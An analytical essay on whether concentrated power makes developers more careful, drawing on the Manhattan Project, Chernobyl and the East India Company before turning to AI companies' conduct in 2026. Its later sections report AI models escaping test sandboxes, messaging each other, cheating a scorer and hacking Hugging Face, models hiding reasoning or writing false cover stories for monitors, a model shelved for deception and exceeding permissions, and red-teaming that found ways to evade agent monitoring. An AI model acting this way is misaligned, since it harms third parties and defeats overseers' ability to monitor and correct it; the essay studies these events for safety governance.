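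Staff can restrain a developer only if they can talk to one another. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had heard and refused detailed terms of surrender, but Truman never saw it.

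The United States also had a financial reason to finish. It spent about $1.8 billion in the project's last three years, more than a hundred times as much as in the three years before. One uranium enrichment plant took 27% of the whole budget, and Ord calculates that 89% of the plant's cost went on building it. By the time the German threat had gone, the Americans had already paid for most of what they needed. A project that nobody would start without a rival may still be worth completing once the factories exist, and the same could be true of an AI project once its developer has filled a data centre with chips.

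The project's leaders also had the Soviet Union in mind as a rival. Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing some 40 years later and didn't claim to remember the exact words. If Groves meant it, the project had always depended less on the rivalry with Germany than its scientists believed.

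This history counts against the view that a developer slows down once it has no rivals. The best reply is that the United States was still at war, and each month of delay could mean thousands more deaths in the Pacific. That gave it a reason to hurry whether or not anyone else was building a bomb. A developer that lost its last rival in peacetime would have much less reason to hurry.

The same scientists did investigate a danger to themselves. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and others later checked it in more detail. This supports the expectation that powerful developers will investigate a threat to their own survival, although the investigation took only a few physicists' time and never required the project to stop. AI developers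 can't settle their worst fear as easily, because no known calculation shows whether a trained model would turn against them.

### The American atomic monopoly

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy its bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Neither side would accept the other's order, and the negotiations failed.

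It is hard to say how sincere the offer was. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). Seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, and kept making bombs while the talks went on. Its stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949.

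The United States was more restrained in using its nuclear bombs than in building them. It never attacked the Soviet Union with them, even when Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948. But for safety, it matters more whether the country used its lead to slow the development of worse weapons.

American scientists had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super", since the war, but they made little progress on it between 1946 and 1949, when the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Museum, they couldn't work out how to study the necessary reaction in a laboratory, so the slow progress may not be a sign that they were being careful.

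The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons, responded by reviewing its entire programme, particularly the Super, or hydrogen bomb. The Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

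The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. The eight members present thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs, and saw no limit to its power except the difficulty of delivering it. Six of them wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

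The committee's main strategic argument was that the United States could safely hold back because of its lead. If the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. An American hydrogen bomb also wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from building its own. The committee's reasoning closely resembles the modern argument that a developer far enough ahead can safely wait.

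The government didn't accept the committee's advice, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York, who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, judged in hindsight that the committee had been basically correct.

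The committee wanted to give up one especially destructive weapon and speed up work on the rest. In the same report, it complained that the country might be producing too little nuclear material and urged the development of atomic bombs for the battlefield. An AI developer could likewise shelve one alarming model while it expands its data centres.

The timing of Truman's decision is the best support here for the view that developers are more careful when they have fewer rivals. The United States went four years without a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then began one five months after the Soviet atomic test ended its monopoly. York points to other reasons for alarm in those years, including the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the founding of the People's Republic of China, but the Soviet test set off the review. The evidence is weaker because the technical obstacles would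 have slowed the work anyway.

American officials didn't know how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb. Three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Officials believed they had years before they faced a nuclear rival, and they spent that time enlarging the stockpile. Their belief counts against the objection that the United States never had a monopoly in the relevant sense because the Soviet Union had been working on a bomb since the war and had a spy, Klaus Fuchs, among the scientists at Los Alamos.

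Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can help design its successor, so the American experience with the bomb may understate both how secure a leading AI developer would feel and how tempted it would be to press on.

### Soviet reactors and the people who ran them

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly with plutonium from Mayak, a secret complex it had rushed to build in the Urals. In September 1957 the cooling failed in a tank of liquid radioactive waste there, and the tank exploded. Over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area. Maps omitted Mayak's own town, so the accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town they showed. The Soviet government didn't publicly admit the accident until 1989.

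Secrecy on that scale protected the industry from angry citizens and kept engineers from learning from each other's accidents. The consequences are clearest in the history of the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's advisers revised their first account of the disaster, includes a report by a Soviet commission that reviewed the design records.

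The worst flaw was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Operators lower them to slow a reactor, and in an emergency they insert them all at once, which took about 18 seconds in the RBMK. Most RBMK rods had a section of graphite below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised there was a column of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in some conditions an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived.

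Soviet engineers had several warnings:

- In November 1975 an RBMK near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The specialists who studied it understood that the design was at fault, but nobody told the people in charge of running the other reactors.
- In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the reactor's science, said that it needed a faster emergency shutdown system. The designers didn't provide one.
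- In late 1983 engineers measured the control rod effect during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, then made none. According to the IAEA's advisers, there seems to have been a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

Unit 4 also started up too early. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the unit began operating before the end of 1983 to meet an energy production deadline, and its managers skipped some commissioning tests. One test that Unit 4 hadn't passed was meant to show whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The operators were carrying out that test on the night of 26 April 1986. They had let the reactor's power fall very low and raised nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the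 emergency button, the power surged within seconds and the reactor exploded. The IAEA's advisers couldn't be certain what began the surge, but thought the rods had probably been decisive.

Two workers died that night, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. The operators had a strong reason to care about safety because their own lives were at risk, but that didn't help them because they didn't know what the button could do. The designers knew about the effect but didn't work at the plant. If an AI developer kept its test results to a small group, most of its engineers could be in the same position, with their lives at risk and no knowledge of the danger.

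The reactors were fairly simple to fix. Less than six weeks after the explosion, Soviet officials announced the main technical improvements, several of which engineers had proposed years earlier. Yet at a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely and didn't mention the rods. Two Soviet reports eventually gave what *Three Decades after Chernobyl* calls "a completely different picture", but not until 1991. Nikolai Shteynberg, who led one of the inquiries, told Nuclear Engineering International that the official who authorised it had warned him of serious political consequences.

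Of the four cases, Chernobyl best supports the view that power removes the pressure to be careful. The state designed, built, ran and inspected the reactors, and no outsider could force it to act on what it knew. The accident also counts against the expectation that developers will respond once a danger becomes visible, since there were warnings up to ten years before the disaster and the remedies were affordable.

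The designers may have misunderstood the danger rather than ignored it. The Soviet commission itself thought that they had never worked out how bad the consequences could be. The IAEA's advisers also kept some of their original criticism of the operators, who changed the test procedure on the spot and put the rods in a position that would have been unsafe even with a better design. Both points are fair, but designers who underestimate a risk still need outside critics, and the advisers thought that a competent independent review would surely have found the faults.

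A harder objection is that the Soviet Union differed from other countries in much more than its lack of critics. Its managers had production targets to meet, and its factories often couldn't supply what engineers asked for. Planners had rated the RBMK the worst of three options for Chernobyl on engineering and economic grounds, but chose it anyway because the equipment was available. A rich AI company would have fewer such problems. It also has millions of users who can publish what goes wrong, which no Soviet reactor had, though not for models it keeps to itself.

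### The East India Company in Bengal

Writers on AI often compare the largest technology companies with the English East India Company. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) does so, while noting that no company monopolises AI yet. The Company began in 1600 as a trading business, and for its first century and a half many others could hold it to account. Robins's *The Bengal Revolution* describes how it competed in Bengal with French, Dutch and Danish traders and borrowed from Indian bankers who were often much richer. When its staff abused their exemption from customs duties, the Nawab, Bengal's ruler, made the Company pay, which happened seven times between 1727 and 1749.

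The Company escaped these limits within about ten years, and no longer needed Bengal's merchants or rulers to agree to anything. In 1757 its troops captured the main French trading post in Bengal. They then defeated the Nawab at the battle of Plassey with the help of conspirators at his court, and replaced him with a ruler of their choice. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Revenue rose from £606,000 in the year before to a peak of £2.5 million two years later. The Company had been shipping silver to Bengal to pay for cloth, but now it could buy the cloth with the Bengalis' taxes, and by 1766 the shipments had stopped.

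In the second half of 1769 the rains failed and destroyed up to half of the crops in parts of Bengal. Earlier rulers had met famines by banning food exports, cutting taxes and handing out grain. The East India Company kept collecting its taxes, by force where necessary, and in February 1771 its council in Calcutta reported that revenue had risen. Some of its employees bought up rice and sold it at famine prices, which reached 40 times their earlier level. The Company spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about 0.5 per cent of its annual revenue there. The governor, Warren Hastings, estimated that ten million people had died. The historian Rajat Datta has argued that the figure was 1.2 million. In London, the shareholders voted themselves a higher dividend three times between December 1769 and March 1771.

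Olson argued that a settled bandit, who expects to rule for a long time, should want to keep his taxpayers alive. The East India Company meant to stay in Bengal, but most of the people who ran Bengal for it hoped to make a fortune and go home. Adam Smith wrote that such a man would be "perfectly indifferent though the whole country was swallowed up by an earthquake". In 1770–71, during the famine, employees sent more than £1 million back to Britain, while the Company's own spending in Bengal was 50% higher than its revenue. AI companies may also be run by people with shorter-term interests than the company itself, if executives and early employees expect to sell their shares long before the worst consequences arrive.

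The British government could have stepped in sooner, but it shared in the profits. From 1767 the Company paid it £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned shares. News of the famine caused outrage in London, but the Company's bankruptcy forced Parliament to act. A banking crisis in 1772 left the Company unable to pay its debts, including nearly £1 million in unpaid taxes, and its directors asked for a rescue.

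Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 on the condition that it cap dividends at 6% until it had repaid the loan. That year's Regulating Act put a governor-general and a council of five in charge of the Company's Indian territories, with three of the five chosen by Parliament. It also let the government read the letters that arrived from India and banned officials from taking presents. The prime minister, Lord North, left the trading monopoly alone because it was the main way to bring India's money to Britain. The changes didn't work well, and the India Act of 1784 went further by creating a Board of Control, a body of government ministers who could overrule the directors on political and military matters. The Company lost the last of its trading monopoly in 1833, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

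The rise of the Company supports the view that power removes the pressure to be careful, because the same business behaved much worse once no rival or ruler in Bengal could punish it. Its later history gives some support to the view that governments can regain control. At its peak, according to Common Dreams, the Company had more than 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, and the state still brought it under control. But the first serious law came 16 years after Plassey and three years after the height of the famine, at a time when the Company needed money. That need gave the government an opening it would not have with an AI developer that never ran short of cash.

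Private power may deserve less of the blame. Famine had struck India long before the Company existed, and the drought of 1769 was exceptionally severe. Famines continued after the Crown took over, including one that killed millions in the 1870s and another in Bengal in 1943. Parliament made the Company answer to Britain, but the people of Bengal had no vote in London or Calcutta. In the terms of selectorate theory, the change of rulers still left those who starved outside the winning coalition. Regulation by an AI developer's own government could likewise leave out many of the people its systems might harm, because they live in other countries.

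The Company could also never operate without thousands of clerks, soldiers and brokers, who stole from it but told the public what it was doing. People in London learned about the famine partly from an eyewitness's letter, printed in a magazine in 1771, and about the Company's misrule from William Bolts, a former employee who published a long attack on it in 1772. A developer whose AI did most of the work would have less trouble with theft, but far fewer people would see what it was doing and be able to tell the public.

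## What AI companies have done as the risks grew

By 2026 the leading AI developers had systems that could break into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, although no AI company rules a country, as the East India Company came to do. The developers' response is the most direct evidence of how they behave as the danger grows. The four views about concentrated power lead us to expect different responses.

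| View | What we would expect companies to do |
|---|---|
| Fewer rivals make a developer more careful | Hurry while rivals are close, and slow down when ahead |
| Competition rewards safety | Fix the faults that customers notice, and advertise the result |
| Power removes the pressure to be careful | Take less care where outsiders can't look, and loosen promises as outsiders matter less |
| Powerful developers pay when it matters | Spend little until there is a clear warning, then spend a lot |

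These predictions overlap, because a company that tightens its safeguards after an embarrassing accident might be protecting its sales, its reputation with regulators or its own survival. Its response is therefore weak evidence for any one of these motives. Its handling of dangers that nobody outside had noticed is more informative.

### Written promises

Safety plans became more common in 2025, but they still leave companies a lot of leeway. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready, even if competitors didn't pause. The same month, OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law by leaving out safeguards that its own plan required.

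OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if a model was both very good at hacking and able to work alone for long periods, and that it believed this model did not meet both conditions (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI's reading may have been right. But the company had written the rule, decided whether it applied and explained its meaning on the day of release, so the rule could hardly have prevented the release.

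Anthropic weakened its promise because competitors hadn't matched it, as people who fear a race between AI companies would expect. OpenAI's dispute fits that view less clearly, since a company with no rivals could have interpreted its own rule just as loosely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The danger became public in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's computers during internal testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring its models' hacking skills in closed-off environments, with weaker safeguards than those on the models it sells. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Many copies of it, working on separate tasks, got around the barriers, reached the internet and began leaving each other messages.

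The copies were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the copies discussed. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the week of the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts their finding that the copies soon learned to produce correct answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to make the automatic scorer accept those answers. About 1,200 copies exchanged messages, and 700 joined the attack. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had reached an answer.

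OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw the unauthorised messages and internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the activity caused an outage. Engineers closed one of the gaps and restarted the tests, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant.

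Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

These dates count against the expectation that developers will act once a danger is visible. People inside OpenAI had been able to see this danger for about six weeks before the attack, and the company did very little until its models had harmed someone else. A more charitable explanation is that the people who saw the signs didn't understand them, and that the people in charge never heard about them. Much the same happened after the 1975 reactor accident near Leningrad.

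The missing precaution also seems to have required little effort. OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Competition is a much weaker explanation for not turning on software a developer already has than for rejecting a precaution that would cause months of delay.

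Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Hugging Face found the intruders with help from a competitor's Chinese open-weight model. It had first tried a closed model, which refused to help, as closed American models generally do with questions about hacking. If two or three cautious companies had controlled every capable model, Hugging Face might have taken longer to learn what was happening. However, criminals can use the same open-weight models.

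Anthropic and Meta both said within weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, so OpenAI wasn't unusually reckless. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its hacking tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. These incidents bear on the earlier disagreement about whether each extra developer adds a separate danger. The models failed in similar ways, as Polborn's account predicts, but the escapes were separate events, so the harm from accidents of this size still adds up.

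### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and did far more in response than it had done in May or June. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and moved staff to security and alignment. It isolated its tests more thoroughly and gave them less internet access. It also began requiring software to monitor the reasoning of any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model used tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also introduced an alignment check that a model has to pass before the company uses it internally.

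OpenAI made these changes in response to both the attack and the greater risks it foresaw from its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety plan. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

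OpenAI also strengthened protection against misuse, where the harm falls mostly on outsiders. In tests that tried to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. That is a disadvantage in a market where customers ask for exemptions, and a simple theory of a race to the bottom wouldn't predict that a company would accept it. However, the government was watching, and Perrigo attributes the closed models' tendency to refuse questions about hacking partly to White House anxiety about arming America's adversaries.

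The delay was fairly short. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Two days later it restarted the large run it had paused, and on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, just over six weeks after admitting responsibility for the attack. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose model might lose first place in two months, but it gave OpenAI very little time to learn to control the most capable system it had ever sold.

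In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. These steps came after the pause, so they can't have caused it, though fear of them might have.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's earlier description of the model as "state-of-the-art" in fields from software engineering to science. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement,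 especially at working without human help.

This is the best recent example of a leading developer giving up a finished product for safety, and it is consistent with all four views. GPT-6 Astra held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time, so OpenAI was ahead and had less to lose by waiting. Customers don't want an assistant that lies to them and exceeds its permissions. Prosecutors were asking questions about the last model that had done so. OpenAI had also just seen what such behaviour could lead to.

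We also don't know how much OpenAI lost by not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the record. A developer that was only afraid of being overtaken would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month, so it had new products to sell, and it may already have expected the next version to be ready soon.

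### What METR found inside the companies

Companies can announce safeguards that don't work, so it matters that outsiders could test some of them. In October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research had spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found several ways an agent could avoid it. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI said in October that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

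The test began with the system in place on the day OpenAI admitted the attack, so it can't show how well the later safeguards work. It does show that the gaps went beyond one badly supervised test. In the months when Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for first place, OpenAI let outsiders look for weaknesses and publish what they found, which a company indifferent to outside opinion wouldn't need to do. But it limited METR and Redwood's study of the attack to the events of 7 to 13 July, although the first signs had appeared in May.

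METR also examined inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing part of the work. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

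Readers outside the company can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose when redactions had affected them, which is more than most outside reviewers could do, but it couldn't show the public much of the evidence behind them.

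Competition made scrutiny harder here. Anthropic had close rivals and could lose its position by publishing the details. Publishing might also speed up the whole race, so there was a safety argument for secrecy as well as a commercial one. A company without rivals would not have this excuse, but it would also have less need to give METR access.

During the same visit, METR tested what Anthropic had told the public in its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the August report. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor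 of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows either basis. METR's criticism may have prompted the change, and so may the law, which penalises companies that mislead investors. Either would be an example of outside pressure working on a rich developer that was ahead on some public tests. The example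 would be modest, though, because admitting that you have crossed a threshold is much easier than stopping there.

In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February report for relying on a survey about the use of the company's models that provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Anthropic then gave METR extensive non-public data for the next review. At least for now, the company was willing to accept scrutiny from a critic in return for credibility.

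### Models without customers

By late November, the people most worried about the strongest models were often the people building them. Mills reported that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Sources also told her that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. If so, monitoring the models' reasoning, the safeguard OpenAI relied on most after July, may already be becoming less useful. The sources were anonymous, and other researchers expect this kind of monitoring to stay useful for years.

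Both companies replied that they might slow down. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. Delaying training is better evidence of caution than delaying a release, because it holds up the making of a model rather than its sale. But Anthropic didn't say how long the delay lasted.

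Some people close to the companies want to keep the strongest models internal and sell only products made using them, in fields such as science and mathematics. That would protect the public from customers who misuse a model. It would also remove most of the outsiders who can now penalise the developer for a faulty model, because competitors couldn't test it and customers couldn't leave over how it behaved.

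The Hugging Face attack suggests that OpenAI takes most care where outsiders are watching. The model mainly responsible had no customers, and it ran without protections that OpenAI gives to models it sells. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get, models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems. Another, innocent explanation is that OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, which the protections would have hidden. That justifies removing the protections for a test, but not leaving the test unmonitored.

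It is also unclear how much the public would have learned if the models had stayed inside OpenAI's own network. The models got into that network too, and could read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. OpenAI published this in August, in its account of an attack that Hugging Face had already announced. OpenAI staff had seen the first unauthorised messages in May, when there was no outside victim, but outsiders didn't hear about them until after the attack.

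### What companies spend on safety

Tracking each company's safety spending as rivals entered and left the market would test all four views. But there is no good public record over time of the money, staff or computing power that any leading developer devotes to safety. OpenAI said after the attack that it was using "significantly more" computing power for monitoring and had delayed research at significant cost, but it gave no figure for either. In 2023 it pledged computing power for alignment, but the pledge does not show how much it went on to use.

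Even honest figures on safety effort over time would be hard to interpret. Training that stops a model from exceeding its instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company could count the work as safety and another as product development. The amount of computing power devoted to safety can also rise while its share of the total falls. Suppose a developer's computing power quadruples in a year while the share it devotes to safety falls from 10% to 5%. It can truthfully say that it has doubled its safety effort, although the computing power it uses for everything else has more than quadrupled. If progress in safety depends on the share, as Gan assumes, that developer has become less careful.

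Delays are easier to observe, but companies choose which ones to mention. For 2026 we know of OpenAI's two-week training pause, the longer hold on its large run, the shelved model and Anthropic's postponed training. We don't know how often either company did the same in earlier years without telling anyone.

### Why the record can't isolate concentration

Almost everything that might affect a developer's caution changed during 2026. Models became much better at hacking, and several of them attacked real systems. Prosecutors opened an investigation, and company leaders called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. If OpenAI was more careful in September than in May, any of these changes could be the reason.

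OpenAI faced much the same rivals in August as it had in May. In May, its staff saw models reaching the internet without permission and training continued, but in August its largest training run was on hold. A developer's caution can therefore change a great deal when concentration hardly changes. In this case, it changed after the harm reached a company that could make it public.

Concentration may still matter. With no close rival, OpenAI might have waited six months instead of six weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, or it might have kept the model to itself and told nobody what had happened in May. We can't tell which from what companies did in 2026, because none of them was ever far enough ahead to have the choice.

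## Can racing be reduced without concentrating power?

No AI company in 2026 had a large enough lead to slow down without risking its position. A government could remove that risk in two ways. It could merge the leading developers, which would leave the new organisation without rivals but make it more powerful than any of them had been. Or it could keep them separate and set the same limit on how fast they can all develop AI, so that none would fall behind by slowing down.

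In Gan's race model, either merging three racing labs or binding them to a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The model doesn't cover how each option affects who holds power. After a merger, dissatisfied customers and staff would have no other frontier developer to go to. Under a common rule they would, but somebody would need enough power over the developers to enforce it.

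### One Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024, updated 2025) compares having one Western AGI project with having several, in terms of racing, security and power.

Merging Western AI companies into a single project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much if the alternative was several well-regulated companies. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips would speed up American development, and a longer lead could give the project more time to pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. The project could also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And politicians who had created the project to beat China might find it harder to pause at the most dangerous point, however long their lead.

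It is also unclear whether merging projects would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems for thieves to break into, and it could use the government's best defences. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to keep powerful models away from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal them.

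Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing developers have the skill to spot secret loyalties in each other's systems and a reason to expose them. Competition also gives each developer a reason to sell its best models, while a single project could keep them for itself. A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Officials could require the project to sell access and accept outside checks, but later officials could drop those requirements, whereas a company can't end competition by its own decision. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

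They concluded that a merger was "probably net bad", but stressed that they were very unsure. They reached this view partly because they put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but add four percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of a takeover starts at 10%, the merger removes only two points and makes things worse overall. If it starts at 50%, the merger removes ten points and is clearly worthwhile. So people who agree about a merger's effects can still disagree about whether to have one, because they start from different estimates of takeover risk.

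Hadshar and Davidson list other ways they could be wrong, and later events make some of these more plausible. They thought governments could fairly easily regulate the race between Western companies, but by December 2026 the United States had no law limiting the speed of that race. China might also be unable to speed up in response to a merger, because it has about a seventh of America's computing capacity. They also expected the US government to be able to protect several projects from theft, but the Anthropic employee who led the revision of the company's safety policy is much less hopeful about stopping state-backed hackers in the next two years. However, a single project would face the same hackers.

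They think how well a government designs either arrangement matters more than which one it chooses. A central project could train and test the basic models, then share versions close to the best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

A government could also make the leading developer sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. That would limit how far ahead any developer could get. It would also reduce the leader's ability to pause alone, since competitors would never be far behind.

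### A project shared between governments

In a note for Forethought on AGI and world government, William MacAskill considers sharing a project between countries. He starts from the possibility that AI will improve so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. He argues that this possibility makes certain features more desirable, but doesn't claim that they are best all things considered.

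He would prefer governments to lead the project. Company boards weren't designed to govern political power, and a government would probably take over a private project anyway, in a hurry and without involving its allies. If several governments were in charge and one became authoritarian, the others could resist.

MacAskill would limit membership to democracies. He doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a worldwide body, and he thinks most of the benefit comes from avoiding rule by one person. A coalition representing 100 million people represents 100 million times as many people as a single ruler does, while expanding it to all eight billion would multiply that number by only 80. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the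 figure was 31%.

Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, with more for larger countries. If every country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If every person had one vote instead, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. MacAskill wants the whole arrangement to expire after some years, as the satellite organisation Intelsat's first agreement did, which would help because fixed shares could become unfair as populations changed.

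Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and assurances that it wouldn't violate their sovereignty. Otherwise they would have a reason to steal its models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it.

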